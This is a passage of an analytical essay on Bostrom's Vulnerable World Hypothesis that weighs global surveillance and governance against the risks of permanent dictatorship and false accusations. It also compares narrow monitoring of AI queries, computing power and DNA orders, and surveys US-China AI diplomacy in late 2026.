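With a Type-2b vulnerability, such as a much worse form of global warming, a government with perfect surveillance could enforce any limit on pollution, but it might refuse to set one while other countries kept polluting. Close surveillance may not even be necessary, because the damage builds up slowly and authorities can punish polluters afterward. The temptation to pollute would be strong. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might take a harmful action if it saved each of them as little as 1 percent of their income.

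Bostrom's remedy for such cases is effective global governance. A world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also make every country meet its limits on pollution.

Global governance matters for Type-1 vulnerabilities too, because surveillance has to cover almost everyone. If one person in a million would use a weapon that can by itself devastate civilization, an unmonitored population of 10,000, about that of Tuvalu, would alone carry a 1 percent risk. Determined attackers could also move there. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to refuse surveillance, including on the grounds that its constitution protects privacy.

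Bostrom thinks that ubiquitous surveillance and effective global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue technological development. Under his hypothesis, the governing authority could be a world government that everyone had agreed to or a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. A superpower would do little to reassure people who fear such control more than the dangerous technology.

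### Permanent dictatorship

The most serious objection to global surveillance is that it could make a dictatorship permanent. A system that can stop any small group from building a weapon can also stop people from organizing an opposition. Dictatorships usually fall to coups, popular revolts or foreign armies, and a worldwide surveillance state could prevent all of these. Bostrom accepts that if the wrong ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good.

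A system on standby carries this risk too. Bostrom quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagined a network of home cameras that the authorities activate only with a warrant. Sanchez argued that even if officials respected the law for many years, the network would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

Suppose the system brings a 0.2 percent chance each year of a permanent dictatorship, or about 10 percent over 50 years. If the chance of devastation over the same period is 39 percent, as in the earlier example, and the system removes nine-tenths of it, the risk of devastation falls by about 35 percentage points, much more than the risk the system adds. If the chance of devastation is only 5 percent, the reduction is 4.5 points, which is less than the added risk. The comparison also depends on which outcome is worse. Survivors of a disaster that killed 15 percent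 of humanity could rebuild, but a permanent dictatorship would by definition never end.

Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make dictatorship less likely, because it could take the place of a more dangerous one that frightened governments would otherwise rush to build during a crisis. This is reasonable if a crisis is likely, but otherwise the careful project creates a danger that might never have existed. Bostrom adds that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for general protection against Type-1 threats.

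### Structured transparency

Bostrom's other reply is that people could design the system to resist abuse. Under structured transparency, several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each official receives only the information that a particular decision requires. For example, software could search everyone's video for signs of an attack and show officials nothing unless it found any. In one version, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized video, and the authorities receive the original only if at least 10 of them vote to investigate.

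Protection against abuse can conflict with reliability. Suppose five independent keyholders control the system. Each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 1 percent chance of failing to approve an urgent, legitimate search in time. The table compares three approval rules.

| Approvals required | Chance that corrupt keyholders can misuse the system | Chance that a legitimate search fails |
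|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Three of five | 0.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| All five | 0.001% | 4.9% |

Requiring all five approvals almost eliminates abuse, but about one legitimate search in 20 fails. Requiring three balances these two risks much better, though legitimate searches would still fail about eight times as often as people could tolerate when a weapon has to work only once.

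The keyholders might not be independent either. If the same government appointed all five, one corrupt leader could control them. Choosing them from rival countries would help, but rivals might also block legitimate searches. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that works well and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely that is. He also warns that a well-designed system could inspire other governments to build copies without the safeguards.

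### False accusations and conformity

As with the filter on questions, most alarms would be false because real threats are so rare. If the system wrongly identified 0.1 percent of 8 billion people as attackers, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each of the 8,000 real attackers. By comparison, about 11 million people are in prison worldwide.

Bostrom thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse at most one innocent person in 10,000. Even then, 800,000 innocent people would lose their freedom.

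However, an alarm does not have to lead to prison. In the High-tech Panopticon, an officer can start by asking for an explanation, and arrests are rare. Bostrom also suggests barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment, or requiring only people on a list of special concern to wear the tags. These measures would harm fewer innocent people, but a list cannot protect against an attacker nobody suspected.

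Bostrom worries that if everything people say and do is on record, even those who are never accused might become more cautious and conventional, and those with unpopular beliefs might have nowhere to hide. Science could suffer too, since many good ideas sound foolish at first. But he thinks a safer society might also have more trust and less need for harsh punishments.

### Whether states are the greater danger

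Tabarrok objects that states have come closer than anyone else to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population in less than four years, and by some estimates the Mongol conquests killed more than 10 percent of the people in the world. No terrorist group has caused deaths on a comparable scale. A global surveillance state would have more power than any of these governments and no foreign rival to stop it.

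Tabarrok also thinks such a state would seek out dangerous technologies. To stay in control, it would want better weapons than its opponents, and Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a country tried to rearm. The state might also block useful inventions that threatened its position, including antidotes to black balls. Connecting an AI that watches everyone to armed police could itself be dangerous.

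History supports the first part of this objection, but that evidence comes from a world in which individuals could not kill millions. If a Type-1 black ball appeared, the past would be a poor guide to which danger was greater. Bostrom also limits his argument to surveillance that can stop acts almost everyone opposes, and to institutions that can settle disputes where failure would be devastating. His argument does not support a government that controls ordinary politics.

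This limit may not last, though. Tabarrok points out that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it well, and that many governments subsidize pollution they could easily tax. Bostrom accepts that either remedy could make the world more vulnerable overall, for example if leaders with more power took more foolish risks.

The objection is weakest against an authority with power over only a few dangerous activities, because it would be much less useful to a would-be dictator.

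### Oracle use, computing power and DNA orders

Bostrom suggests that efforts to protect civilization might begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. For biology, he proposes tracking important materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory workers, and having suppliers verify their customers. The table compares three narrow forms of monitoring with general surveillance.

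| What the authorities monitor | What they might notice | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle use | A user who keeps asking dangerous questions | Questions to a downloaded or stolen model |
| Computing power | Large data centers and training runs | A few hours' use of an existing model |
| DNA synthesis orders | Orders for dangerous genetic sequences | Weapons that need no synthetic DNA |
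| Everyone's activities | Most visible preparations | Attacks by governments, and preparations that look ordinary |

A company that runs an oracle can monitor questions more easily than a government can monitor what people make at home. It can connect questions that seem harmless separately, and it can alert the police before anyone buys materials. But its records reveal customers' private thoughts and business secrets, so structured transparency would be useful here too.

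The law requires little of this. California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Neither requires developers to verify the identity of everyone who asks their models a question.

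Monitoring computing power is practical because advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and large data centers are hard to hide. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 calculations. The United States briefly had a similar reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26, but Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

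These thresholds apply to training a model, which takes far more computing than asking it a question. The computing OpenAI used for its average mathematical result in October 2026 would not stand out in a data center. A government might therefore use monitoring to find out who could build an oracle, but not what its users had learned.

Governments can also restrict who rents computing power. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The limits are meant to preserve an American lead, but similar controls could keep dangerous users away from large computers.

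DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, and many check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening affects most people very little. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies provide all synthetic DNA, so that people could not buy their own synthesis machines.

Governments have relied mainly on voluntary screening and conditions on research funding. In 2024 the United States told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. As long as rules differ between countries, a customer can look for a supplier in a country with weaker rules.

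Several narrow measures could together be quite effective against a biological weapon. If monitoring of oracle use, DNA screening and laboratory checks each independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, only one in a thousand would get through. Together they would be as effective as a surveillance system that stops 99.9 percent of attempts, and far less intrusive. But only the monitoring of oracle use would help against a weapon that people could make from household materials, and only until the answer became public.

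### International agreements in late 2026

Countries have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but nothing they have agreed to comes close to the global governance that Bostrom describes. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on September 24 that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, but their officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

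The next day the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. China confirmed both but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help both countries recognize a model that gives dangerous answers. Direct alerts could help them contain an answer that had already leaked, though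 a government might hesitate to describe a new weapon to its main rival.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement might reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not stop leaders who had decided to strike first. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

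The two governments also disagree about regulation. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Over the summer, Xi had called for more laws, technological monitoring and early warning systems. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". According to HuffPost Greece, Trump later told NBC that he and Xi had agreed at least minimal guardrails would be good, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions.

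The main new agreement in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). An auditor might find that a company was failing to monitor dangerous questions, but could not force the company to monitor them, and would have no access to companies that had not signed.

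The terms that the United States and China have announced do not include inspections, so neither country can check how the other tests or monitors its models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Even if they agreed there to start work on inspections, the nuclear precedent suggests a long wait. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but its inspectors did not begin routinely checking all declared nuclear material in most countries without the bomb until the 1970s.
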